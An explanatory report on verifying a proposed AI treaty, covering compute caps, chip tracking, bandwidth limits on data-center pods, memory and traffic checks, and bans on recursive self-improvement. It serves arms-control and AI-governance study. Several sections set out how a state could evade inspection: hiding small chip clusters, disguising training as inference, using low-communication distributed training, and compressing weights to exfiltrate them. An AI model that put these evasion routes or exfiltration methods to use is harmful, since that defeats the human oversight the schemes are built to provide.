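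Finding the world's AI chips would be a large job. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that there were already millions and that, as far as they knew, nobody kept a central record of them. Governments could search sales records, electricity use and satellite images, and question the technicians who build data centers. Scher and colleagues expect a site with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

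Those last two sizes matter because the cap is so low. At the rate used above, 1,000 hidden chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, and 100 in less than four months. A state could therefore break the rule in a building that its rival might never find. However, a model trained slightly above the cap would presumably be no more dangerous than those of 2025 if methods had not improved. The same 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the low cap gives inspectors time to find a violation before it becomes serious.

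New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies make most of the specialized memory that AI chips require. Inspectors would monitor production at these companies and track each chip to a declared data center. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too.

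Taiwan is an awkward case because China claims the island and would not welcome Taiwan signing a treaty between states. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggest a similar arrangement for its chip plants.

In principle, chips could be located remotely. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which servers around the world send a chip a signal and time its reply, which shows the maximum distance between the chip and each server. The chip identifies itself with a secret digital key. If its owner extracts the key, they can use another chip to send the replies and move the original undetected. Scher and Thiergart doubt that present chips could protect their keys against a capable government. They think secure replacements would take at least two years to develop, and until then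 people would have to count the chips in person.

### Accounting for the chips' time

After locating the chips, inspectors need to find out what they are used for. Each data center would keep a log of its work, and inspectors would try to confirm enough of it to rule out a forbidden run. They could subtract verified use from total capacity and check whether the remainder is enough for such a run, but this is much harder with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP than with one of 10²⁶. If 5 percent of its chips' time were unaccounted for, the state with a million chips could use that time to pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 14 hours. To rule out a forbidden run in any given month by subtraction alone, it would have to account for 99.9 percent of its chips' time.

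In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log their work in chip-hours and disclose how much goes to research that makes models more capable. In their example, a company reduces that share from 66 percent to 20 percent. They concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough to confirm such a large reduction, but it could miss a training run of 10²⁴ operations, which 6 percent of a million chips could complete in half a day.

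Inspectors would therefore have to distinguish training from inference. The methods of 2025 made this somewhat easier, because training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does. Limits on bandwidth can therefore hinder training more than inference. Power use is another clue, but Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could accept a 20 percent slowdown in training to make it look like inference. They propose that an inspector read the code once while measuring the power it draws, then check later measurements against that record. Governments could also seal each chip in a box with a small trusted processor that monitors its activity, and design the box to destroy the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers might develop such boxes in one to two years and fit them to existing chips in another year.

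A further check is to repeat some of the work. The operator supplies enough information about a logged job for inspectors to run part of it again, in a data center that both sides trust, and see whether the results match. Suppose that a share x of the log is false and that inspectors repeat n entries chosen at random. If a repeat always exposes a false entry, the chance that they miss every one is

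(1 − x)ⁿ

For a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false entry, inspectors must repeat about 3/x entries, where x is the fraction of the log that is false. If 5 percent is false, 60 entries are enough. If only 0.1 percent is false, which is all the million-chip state would need in a month, inspectors must repeat about 3,000. That is a lot of work but perhaps manageable if the entries are short.

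Secrecy is the bigger obstacle. To repeat a job, inspectors need the code and often the weights, and Scher and Thiergart expect governments in a tense AI race to guard these as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. The trusted data center could in principle reveal only whether a job matched the log, but each side would have to believe that it leaked nothing to the other. Scher and Thiergart think that would be hard to achieve. They also consider it difficult overall to rule out large training runs, but say that more physical access can often make up for missing technology.

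The draft treaty follows that advice. Inspectors would at first have continuous access to the chips, and owners would have to switch off any hardware whose use they could not verify. This severe rule is probably what makes the scheme credible, since a chip that is switched off cannot train anything. It also gives data center owners a strong reason to help inspectors.

### How a fixed cap loosens

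By 2024, researchers were already debating whether it made sense to limit computation. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds were likely to fail because the relationship between computation and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds for the narrower purpose of choosing which models deserve closer scrutiny, because regulators can measure training computation early and it tends to rise with capability. They did not think computation alone should determine what happens to a model.

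Scher and Thiergart cited Heim and Koessler in treating large training runs as a proxy for danger, but doubted that the proxy would stay good enough. The draft treaty relies on this proxy much more heavily than Heim and Koessler recommended, because exceeding the computation limit is itself a violation.

Algorithmic progress is the main reason to side with Hooker. Suppose that better methods divide the computation needed for a given capability by g every year. After t years, a run of B FLOP yields a model that would have taken

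B × gᵗ

at the start. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that g has historically been about 3, and MIRI adds that newer data suggest a much faster trend. The table compares that rate with one twice as high. The last two columns show how long 16 H100s would need to match a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began.

| Years | Value of 10²⁴ FLOP at g = 3 | Value of 10²⁴ FLOP at g = 6 | 16 H100s at g = 3 | 16 H100s at g = 6 |
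|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 730 days | 730 days |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 243 days | 122 days |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 81 days | 20 days |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 27 days | 3 days |

After three years at the faster rate, a legal training run would match the capability of one that once needed more than twice the computation allowed by the illustrative clause. The coalition could lower the cap to compensate. To hold capability steady, the cap would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years at the slower rate, or 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP at the faster one. The second figure is below the level at which the draft starts to require monitoring.

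Anthropic has since published evidence that training computation predicts capability less well than outsiders had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan attributed most of the recent gains in capability to algorithmic progress. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training computation. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

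Companies usually keep secret how much computation they use to train their models, which makes it hard to choose a cap. Scher and colleagues had confident estimates for only some of the existing models they compared with their thresholds. If training a leading model in 2026 takes about 10²⁶ FLOP, the draft's cap is about a hundredth of that. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, they would close that gap in about four years. If they became six times as efficient each year, it would take about two and a half.

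In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that depend on verifying computation. If a frontier model needs fewer chips, a secret project is easier to hide. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic was describing most of its models and that the strongest might well have used more. Nesov guessed that even with the newest methods, a developer would need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match Anthropic's Fable 5.0. This estimate rests on guesses about a company that publishes little, but if it is right, the draft's cap still has a wide margin for now.

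A low cap may also lose its effect more slowly than the table implies. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, is a design that makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ FLOP only 10% more efficient. If real improvements follow that pattern, progress measured at the frontier overstates what a developer could gain below the cap, though nobody has published the data needed to tell by how much.

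Some evidence also suggests that holding back large training runs achieves little while research continues. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next pretraining run. The company's researchers would keep working in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the AI Futures Project's model estimated this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. A short delay at one company is a far weaker measure than a lasting ceiling for everyone, so the estimate is of little use for predicting how much the draft treaty would achieve. But it is consistent with the view that a treaty that restrained training but not research would lose much of its effect.

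### A low cap that can move

Scher and colleagues anticipated most of this. They put the cap below the 2025 frontier partly because they expected methods to improve before any treaty took effect, which MIRI imagined would take one to two years. The coalition's technical staff could also test models trained in the monitored range, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. If those models became more capable each year, the staff would know that methods were still improving and could propose a lower cap.

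Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical staff can lower the thresholds at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus, so a state that was doing well under the old cap could block a lower one. The 2015 Iran deal differs in this respect, because Iran agreed in advance to limits on better centrifuges. The treaty could instead lower the cap by a set factor each year unless both states agreed otherwise. A veto would then preserve the scheduled reductions, though the factor would be a guess.

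More importantly, they reply that a treaty should also restrict research on AI methods, a proposal that belongs with bans on self-improving systems. They argue that computation and algorithms both drive progress, so a treaty that limited only one would let capabilities grow through the other. Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. A coalition that revised its cap once a year could fall far behind after such a discovery.

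Without the research limits, the coalition would have to keep lowering the cap until it was inspecting home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this and think it would be wrong to try. One reader of MIRI's explanation suggested that 10²⁰ FLOP might already be enough for superintelligence, given the right methods. A single H100 can do that much computation in about 27 hours. No inspection system could prevent a training run that small, and the reader concluded that a sensible plan should not depend on preventing one. The cap therefore offers protection only to the extent that dangerous AI needs a lot of computation. That was a reasonable assumption in 2025, and still is for the most capable models, but Scher and colleagues warn that a different approach to AI might make it false.

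### What each side would give up

The draft would require more of the United States and China than any agreement that only monitors training. Both would stop building better general-purpose models indefinitely and let each other's inspectors into their data centers. The United States would also give up its lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Giving up such a short lead is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a lasting one, although the United States may not see it that way.

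In exchange, members could keep their chips, run existing models and buy new hardware, while countries outside the treaty would be cut off from AI chips. Inspections would also cover military and intelligence sites, using less intrusive methods. Members would probably resist these inspections for the same reasons that Iraq obstructed its weapons inspectors. The draft also allows members to respond to a project aimed at superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes.

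If states keep their chips, they could break the ban quickly. A state with a million chips could expel the inspectors and complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days, whereas the Iran deal aimed for a year's warning. Scher and colleagues concede that breakout might be fast, and that dismantling the chips and the factories could make it take a decade or more. They rejected that option because it would also end today's useful applications of AI. They rely instead on inspectors to raise the alarm, and on keeping the chips in known places where other governments could disable them. The draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving, but a state rushing to complete a run would be unlikely to do so.

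Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign. MIRI's *Summary* therefore proposes gradual steps, starting with domestic tracking of chips and a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Advance notice of major training runs would come next, and binding limits only later. The promise is a rule on behavior, much like the clause about the grid, and the two governments would make it before they had any way to check compliance.

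## Limits on network links and memory in data centers

The draft treaty would let its members keep their chips and keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish inference from training. One proposal is to wire data centers so that their chips can run a model but cannot easily train a large one. Owners would divide the chips into pods, small groups with fast links inside and very slow links to everything else. A pod can answer text queries on its own, but the slow links would slow down a large training run, which needs many pods to exchange data constantly. Dividing the chips into pods is a structural bound, and capping how much data each pod may send or receive is a resource bound.

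### From sealed sets to slow links

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 as the "fixed set." *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how it would work. The builder of a pod would authorize each chip to connect at high speed only to the others in the same pod. If the chips detected an unauthorized change, such as an extra chip, they would stop working. In a more flexible version, each chip would have a cryptographic identity and a limit on how many others it could exchange data with. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, could raise that limit.

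Both versions depend on security features that a capable government might defeat. An attacker might not have to defeat them on every chip, because a few compromised devices could carry data between pods that are supposed to be separate. A fixed set also makes it awkward to replace chips, which fail fairly often in large clusters.

Scher and Thiergart proposed putting the limit in the network equipment rather than in the chips, so that states could apply it to chips they already own. The chips would be grouped into pods of 128, enough to run a large model efficiently. A physical switch would set each pod's outside connection to either a normal data-center speed, such as 400 gigabits a second, or about 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second. Inspectors would check the switches with cameras and random visits, without needing to see any code, weights or data. A metal cage around each pod could block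 hidden radio links. Scher and Thiergart rated the scheme's feasibility as high and thought it would take less than two years to develop.

### What has to cross the link

In ordinary large-scale training, each pod holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. At every step it computes a gradient, a list of proposed adjustments with one number for each weight. The pods average their gradients before they take the next step. If a model has N weights and each number takes up b bytes, a pod must send about N × b bytes per step and receive as many. Over a link that carries R bytes a second in each direction, this takes

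t = N × b / R

For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, the gradient is 200 gigabytes. Sending it under a cap of 1 megabyte a second takes 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. If a step normally takes 10 seconds, the cap makes training 20,000 times slower, and a run of 100,000 steps would last more than 600 years.

Inference needs far less bandwidth. Two bytes are roughly enough to identify one token, a piece of text from the model's vocabulary, so a pod that handles 10,000 tokens a second moves about 20 kilobytes a second, one-fiftieth of what the cap allows. Scher and Thiergart estimated that each pod needed 131 GB a second to train Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, and 85 kilobytes a second to run inference on it. Training needed about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth, so a cap could be set well below what training needs and well above what inference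 needs.

The cap also hinders legitimate work, because a model's weights take up as much space as its gradient. Loading the 200 GB model into a pod would take 2.3 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest briefly allowing the fast setting, perhaps once every 48 hours.

A slow link also protects the weights from theft. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, pointed out that weights are unusually large files. A company could limit the total data leaving its servers so that customers still receive answers, but even a thief who controlled the servers could not get the weights out. Anthropic's security measures already include such limits.

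A cap low enough to stop training may still be too loose to stop theft of the weights. A delay of 2.3 days at every step would make training impractical, but a thief has to send the file only once. Scher and Thiergart cite early work suggesting that a thief could compress weights to about one bit each. This would shrink the 200 GB file to 12.5 GB, which takes three and a half hours to send at 1 MB/s and 28 hours at 1 Mb/s. Limiting the total upload would be safer than limiting only the speed. The periodic fast setting should work only for incoming data, since otherwise a thief could wait for it.

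### Training with less communication

The calculation assumes that pods exchange full gradients at every step, but researchers have been finding ways to avoid this. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each pod trains its own copy of the model for H steps without exchanging data with the others. The pods then share the changes in their weights, average them and resume from the same updated weights. This divides the total traffic by H. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, sends different parts of the model at different times and lets the chips keep working during the transfer.

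Developers can also compress the data they send. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart guessed that a cheater could cut communication a hundredfold by exchanging data less often and another hundredfold by compressing it. The table applies both reductions to the model with 10¹¹ weights.

| Method | Average data per step | Time at 1 MB/s | Time at 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 200 GB | 2.3 days | 18.5 days |
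| Hundredfold saving | 2 GB | 33 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Ten-thousandfold saving | 20 MB | 20 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds |

With a hundredfold saving, training at 1 MB/s is 200 times slower than normal. With both savings, it is only twice as slow, which would hardly deter a government. The stricter cap of 1 Mb/s makes it 16 times slower. Scher and Thiergart's example gives a slowdown of about 100 times, because their model was four times as large and each training step took less time. The cap is therefore weakest against smaller models, because training them requires sending less data.

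Their guess has held up well. They based the compression figure on experiments in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, and admitted that it might not carry over to pretraining. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that a recent distributed pretraining run, Covenant-72B, compressed its traffic 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) estimates that such methods reduce overall traffic a thousandfold or more.

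Spreading the work also wastes computation, because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training computation. Naively extending the trend to 10,000 sites implies that training would take six times as much computation. A state with a million chips in pods of 128 would have about 7,800 pods, so it would need nearly that much. Without any caps, those chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. With a 16-fold slowdown as well as the wasted computation, training an equally good model would occupy every chip in the country for about nine months.

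That estimate is crude, and the margin could shrink. Epoch AI notes that in the DiLoCo paper, training ran for 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. If that worked as well for a frontier model, the nine months would fall to less than two.

Research on distributed training has ordinary commercial uses, so negotiators cannot count on it stopping. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) presents a method for keeping large training runs going when chips fail. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, conventional training did useful work only 40 percent of the time, even when it could adjust to failures. Dividing the chips into 16 loosely connected groups raised this to 86 percent, and in real training experiments the method produced models about as good as conventional ones. Europe has another reason to pursue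 distributed training, which RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* finds could let the continent combine clusters that are individually too small for frontier work.

### Small clusters and a memory threshold

Rahman modeled a different kind of cheating, in which a developer spreads a run over many small, unregistered sites linked by ordinary internet connections, each within the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Rahman estimated that the hardware would cost $1.6 million to pass 10²⁴ FLOP within two years, $31 million to pass 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion to pass 10²⁶. The cost rises so steeply because more sites waste more computation and a small site cannot hold a large model. The largest of these runs would produce a model no better than one from a well-organized run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

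These connections carry 100 Mb/s, a hundred times what Scher and Thiergart's cap allows, so Rahman's result does not show that the cap would fail. It does show that a treaty cannot safely exempt a cluster from inspection just because its connection is slow, and that MIRI's ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be cheap to evade.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes a limit on memory in response. The original draft defined a small cluster by computing speed alone, so a cheater could choose chips with a lot of memory for their speed and fit a larger model at each site. Under the amended definition, owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. A state could still afford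 such a run, but would have to keep many more sites secret.

### Where to set the cap

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training sent roughly 1 to 3 GB a second between the servers, while answering text queries sent about 10 KB a second. Scher and Thiergart had worried that images and video might not fit through a slow link. In this test, image generation peaked at about 700 KB a second, and video stayed lower because each clip took so long to compute. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concluded that a cap of 1 MB a second would allow text, image and video generation but still block training.

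They also tested DiLoCo on a model with 8 billion weights, where it cut the traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. Sending that much at 1 MB/s would still take 28 hours, so they judge that the cap withstands this kind of cheating. The test was small, though, and relied on monitoring software running on the Prover's own machines. A real agreement would need some assurance that the software covered every link and that nobody had tampered with it.

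Their figures also suggest that the stricter cap of 1 Mb/s would obstruct image generation, which at 700 kilobytes a second would exceed it more than five times over. Text may also be hard to fit under the cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 modern chips can each process up to 10,000 tokens a second, which comes to 1.4 megabytes a second at two bytes per token. Compression would help, since Scher and Thiergart expect that it could shrink a token to less than one bit. Negotiators would probably need separate caps for text and images. Faster inference would be a reason to raise the caps and better distributed training a reason to lower them, so they would probably also need frequent revision.

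A change in how developers train models could weaken these limits more. Scher and Thiergart describe a future in which most of the computation goes into generating high-quality data and comparatively little into updating the weights. Generating data is inference, so capped pods could do it at full speed. Reinforcement learning already works partly this way, because a model has to produce outputs before anyone can score them.

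Governments might find a cap easier to accept than a training ban backed by full inspection of their data centers. Under a cap, their chips would keep serving customers, and inspectors would learn little about what the chips were computing. A government could also undo the cap quickly by switching the fast links back on. Scher and Thiergart see this as an advantage if training later becomes safe, but they compare the danger of a quick reversal to the American withdrawal from the Iran deal.

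The cap's biggest weakness is that it limits what a state can train but not how it uses the models it already has. A 2,000-token script for attacking industrial controllers takes up about 4 kilobytes, so a pod limited to 1 MB/s could send out 250 such scripts every second. The cap might prevent a state from training a model that writes better scripts, but an inspector who measures only traffic could not tell a pod that helps hackers from one that helps grid engineers.

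### Checking what is in memory

Inspectors could also check what a pod has in its memory. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a test in which the Verifier fills the memory with incompressible random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces and times the replies. If the Prover has kept some space free for a hidden model, it must have stored part of the random data elsewhere, and fetching it takes longer. A server can read its own memory in about 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, while getting the data from another server takes one or two microseconds.

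A pod of 128 H100s has about 10,000 GB of fast memory, so a hidden copy of the 200 GB model would displace 2 percent of the random data. Each request would then have a 2 percent chance of landing on a missing piece, and about 150 requests would be enough for a 95 percent chance of finding one. The test also erases whatever the memory held before. Repeating it without warning could force a secret training run to restart from its last saved copy, if the owner had managed to save one elsewhere.

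Cankaya estimates that the test would take tens of minutes for a pod's fast memory and hours for its solid-state drives, and the pod cannot do useful work during that time. The method is also immature. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that timing requests over a network can reveal whether data sits in one server or the one next to it. The delays are small, and network equipment adds variation.

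### Recording the traffic and repeating the work

The same design includes a way to find out what a pod has been computing, again without either side trusting the other's chips. It uses network taps, devices that copy the data crossing a link. A tap at the edge of a pod turns the traffic into hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data change but do not reveal the contents. Only the hashes leave the building. The Prover keeps the original data and independently computes the same hashes to check that the tap is sending out nothing else.

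Later the Verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The Prover must supply the matching data, along with the model and its settings, to a sealed room inside the data center. The Prover, the Verifier and a third party each provide their own computers for the room. Each party's computers repeat the computation and check whether the result matches the record and whether the work was legal. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the parties investigate.

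Cankaya uses separate computers because it is so hard to prove that a chip has not been sabotaged. Researchers have hidden malicious changes in a chip's chemical composition without altering its visible layout. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The parts of Cankaya's system that both sides must trust are mostly optical, such as the splitters that copy a light signal. The simplest splitters are made of two glass fibers fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

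As with the repeated log entries in the last section, the number of checks depends on how much cheating the Verifier wants to rule out, not on how many chips the Prover owns. Sampling also helps deter cheating, because a state that wants to cheat in secret has to avoid every check, and a single failure could expose it.

One reader of the draft objected that repeating a computation exactly would require developers to freeze their software and give up many useful tools. Cankaya answered that most inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this but maintained that training was much harder to repeat exactly. Innocent hardware faults can also look like cheating and cause false alarms. If faults are common, a cheater can hide among them, and inspectors may learn to ignore the alarms. Cankaya has not settled how the parties would tell a malfunction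 from a violation. The design covers only the data centers that the Verifier knows about, so it also needs chip tracking.

Taps, unlike a cap, can help enforce a rule on behavior. The computers in the sealed room could check the sampled answers for forbidden uses, such as help with an attack on a power grid. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors for this, though nobody knows how reliable they would be or how easily a cheater could fool them.

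Sampling is much better at verifying how a state uses most of its chips than at catching a rare, dangerous answer. In one of Cankaya's examples, a state runs 200,000 chips that handle about 17 billion requests a day. About 11,000 checks a day could show that fewer than 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rules. The state could still produce nearly 5 million forbidden answers a day, and one might be enough to cause a blackout.

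Those daily checks would use zero-knowledge proofs, which Cankaya treats as a possible replacement for the sealed room. These let the Prover show that it did a computation correctly without revealing the private data. The proofs take a lot of computation. Proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights took one chip more than 13 minutes, although with random sampling, about 100 chips would be enough to produce the proofs for the whole fleet in the example.

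Engineers have started to build parts of this system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is also working on erasing memory. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team attacks the verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. In July 2026, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI development. These projects are still pilots, and no rival governments have used such a system on each other's data centers.

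### Six layers of verification

Because any of these methods might fail, Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent ones. They designed the combination for projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Gives the most detailed view of a chip's work | States may distrust the supplier and have to replace insecure chips |
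| Network taps | Could work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors, such as power meters | Could work with existing chips | Probably need separate, trusted computers to check the declared work |
| Whistleblower programs | Simple, with precedents | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Depend on how well accomplices can lie |
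| National intelligence | A state may be able to act alone | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

The benefit of using six layers depends on how independent they are. If each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss 1 in 64 violations. But a small and loyal team could defeat both interviews and whistleblower programs, and taps and sensors may rely on the same trusted computers to repeat computations. If the three technical layers always failed together, and so did the three that rely on people, but the two groups failed independently of each other, 1 in 4 violations would escape.

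Baker and colleagues think states would need relatively little preparation to use the layers that rely on people. They expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. A bandwidth cap might suit this early period, because breaking it would require a technician to do the rewiring, and that technician could tell an inspector.

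## Bans on AI systems that improve themselves

Limits on chips and networks weaken as researchers find better methods, and AI systems now do a growing part of that research. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI completed 26 percent of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* If each model helps to build a better one, progress could accelerate. This process is called recursive self-improvement (RSI), and some politicians and campaigners want to ban it.

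"Self-improvement" can refer to several activities. A running system might change its own weights, which would make it a different model. It might keep the same weights but rewrite its instructions, take notes or build software tools for later use. Or it might do research for a separate model that will replace it, by designing experiments, writing training code and producing data. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* covers most of these activities with a definition that includes changes to a system's "architecture, training process, or underlying code". The definition also requires the improved version to make further improvements. A single round of improvement would not count, so an inspector would have to follow a chain of models over time.

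### Fingerprints for weights

A ban on systems that change their own weights is a structural bound, and the check is simple. When a developer registers a model, a program computes a hash of the weights, the kind of short fingerprint that network taps would use for traffic. Later an inspector computes the hash again. If w₀ is the registered set of weights and w is the set now in use, the model passes when

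H(w) = H(w₀)

With a 256-bit hash, the chance that an altered file has the same hash as the original by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a match for the standard hash functions. The hash does not reveal the weights, so a state could safely give it to a rival. At a gigabyte a second, hashing a 200 GB model takes less than four minutes.

The inspector has to confirm that the file on the disk is the one producing the answers, which might require rerunning some of the model's computations. The register must also cover small add-on files that alter a model's behavior without changing its main weights. Converting the weights to a more compact number format changes the hash without improving the model. A state could also keep an unregistered copy elsewhere and let it modify itself. Still, for a declared model in a declared data center, comparing hashes is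 one of the easiest checks in AI arms control.

Hashing does not work nearly as well for tools and notes. An agent that works for hours may update its notes at every step, so the hash would keep changing in normal use. A treaty could instead require operators to erase the notes after each task. Inspectors could spot-check that, but agents would be much less useful without their notes from earlier tasks.

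Automated research leaves the researcher's own weights unchanged. Training produces the next model's weights from a method a, a set of data d and an amount of computation c:

w₁ = T(a, d, c)

This formula doesn't depend on who thought of a. If an AI and a human proposed the same method, the resulting weights could be identical. Evidence of who did the research has to come from chat transcripts, code histories and the people involved. A researcher could ask a model for an idea at home, type up the code by hand and leave no sign in the data center of the model's role. People who want a ban worry most about this kind of self-improvement.

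### What the proposed texts forbid

| Proposal | Operative words | What an inspector must find out |
|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | "No AIs improving other AIs" | Whether an AI contributed to an improvement |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research | What a system could do if someone asked |
| 2025 draft agreement | Research that "advances toward artificial superintelligence or endangers the agreement's verifiability" | What researchers are working on |
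| Amodei's waiting period | A new model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities" of later ones | What people use a model for |

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Its ban on AI that improves AI applies to "found systems," which developers find by mathematical optimization instead of writing the rules themselves. An inspector could fairly easily tell whether a system fits that definition, because it depends on how the system was built, but the ban itself is a rule on behavior.

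Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced the American bill in September 2026. According to their *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the text mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. The bill instead lists six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of them. The table quotes the first trait, which sets no number for "greatly." A system could break this rule without ever doing research, because having the capacity is enough.

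The same bill also limits computing resources. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. An inspector would find that clause much easier to check than the list of traits.

In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the research restrictions apply to people, whatever tools they use. They are meant to cover only work that leads toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. The second category would presumably include better ways to train a model over slow network connections. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. This might work for a large laboratory, but automation reduces the number of people who know about a project. Suppose each insider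 independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting a secret project. The chance that nobody reports it is less than 1 percent with 500 insiders, but 82 percent with 20.

Of the four, only the waiting period is defined mainly by a number, which would be 60 to 90 days at first. That number sets only how long the prohibition lasts, so an inspector still has to determine what people did with the model during that time.

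### Making a new model wait

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists a speed limit on self-improvement as one of five principles for legislation. No one could use a new model with significantly greater capabilities to improve its successors until a waiting period had passed, and a government agency could extend that period substantially. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly short because, even if self-improvement took six more generations of models to become truly dangerous, six 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

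The effect on progress may differ from the length of the wait, because each delayed model also delays the research it would have done. Lifland modeled the rule as starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement, which is a generous assumption.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
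| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians have wide uncertainty ranges. A developer might release many small upgrades, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. It could also collect untested ideas during the wait and try them all afterward.

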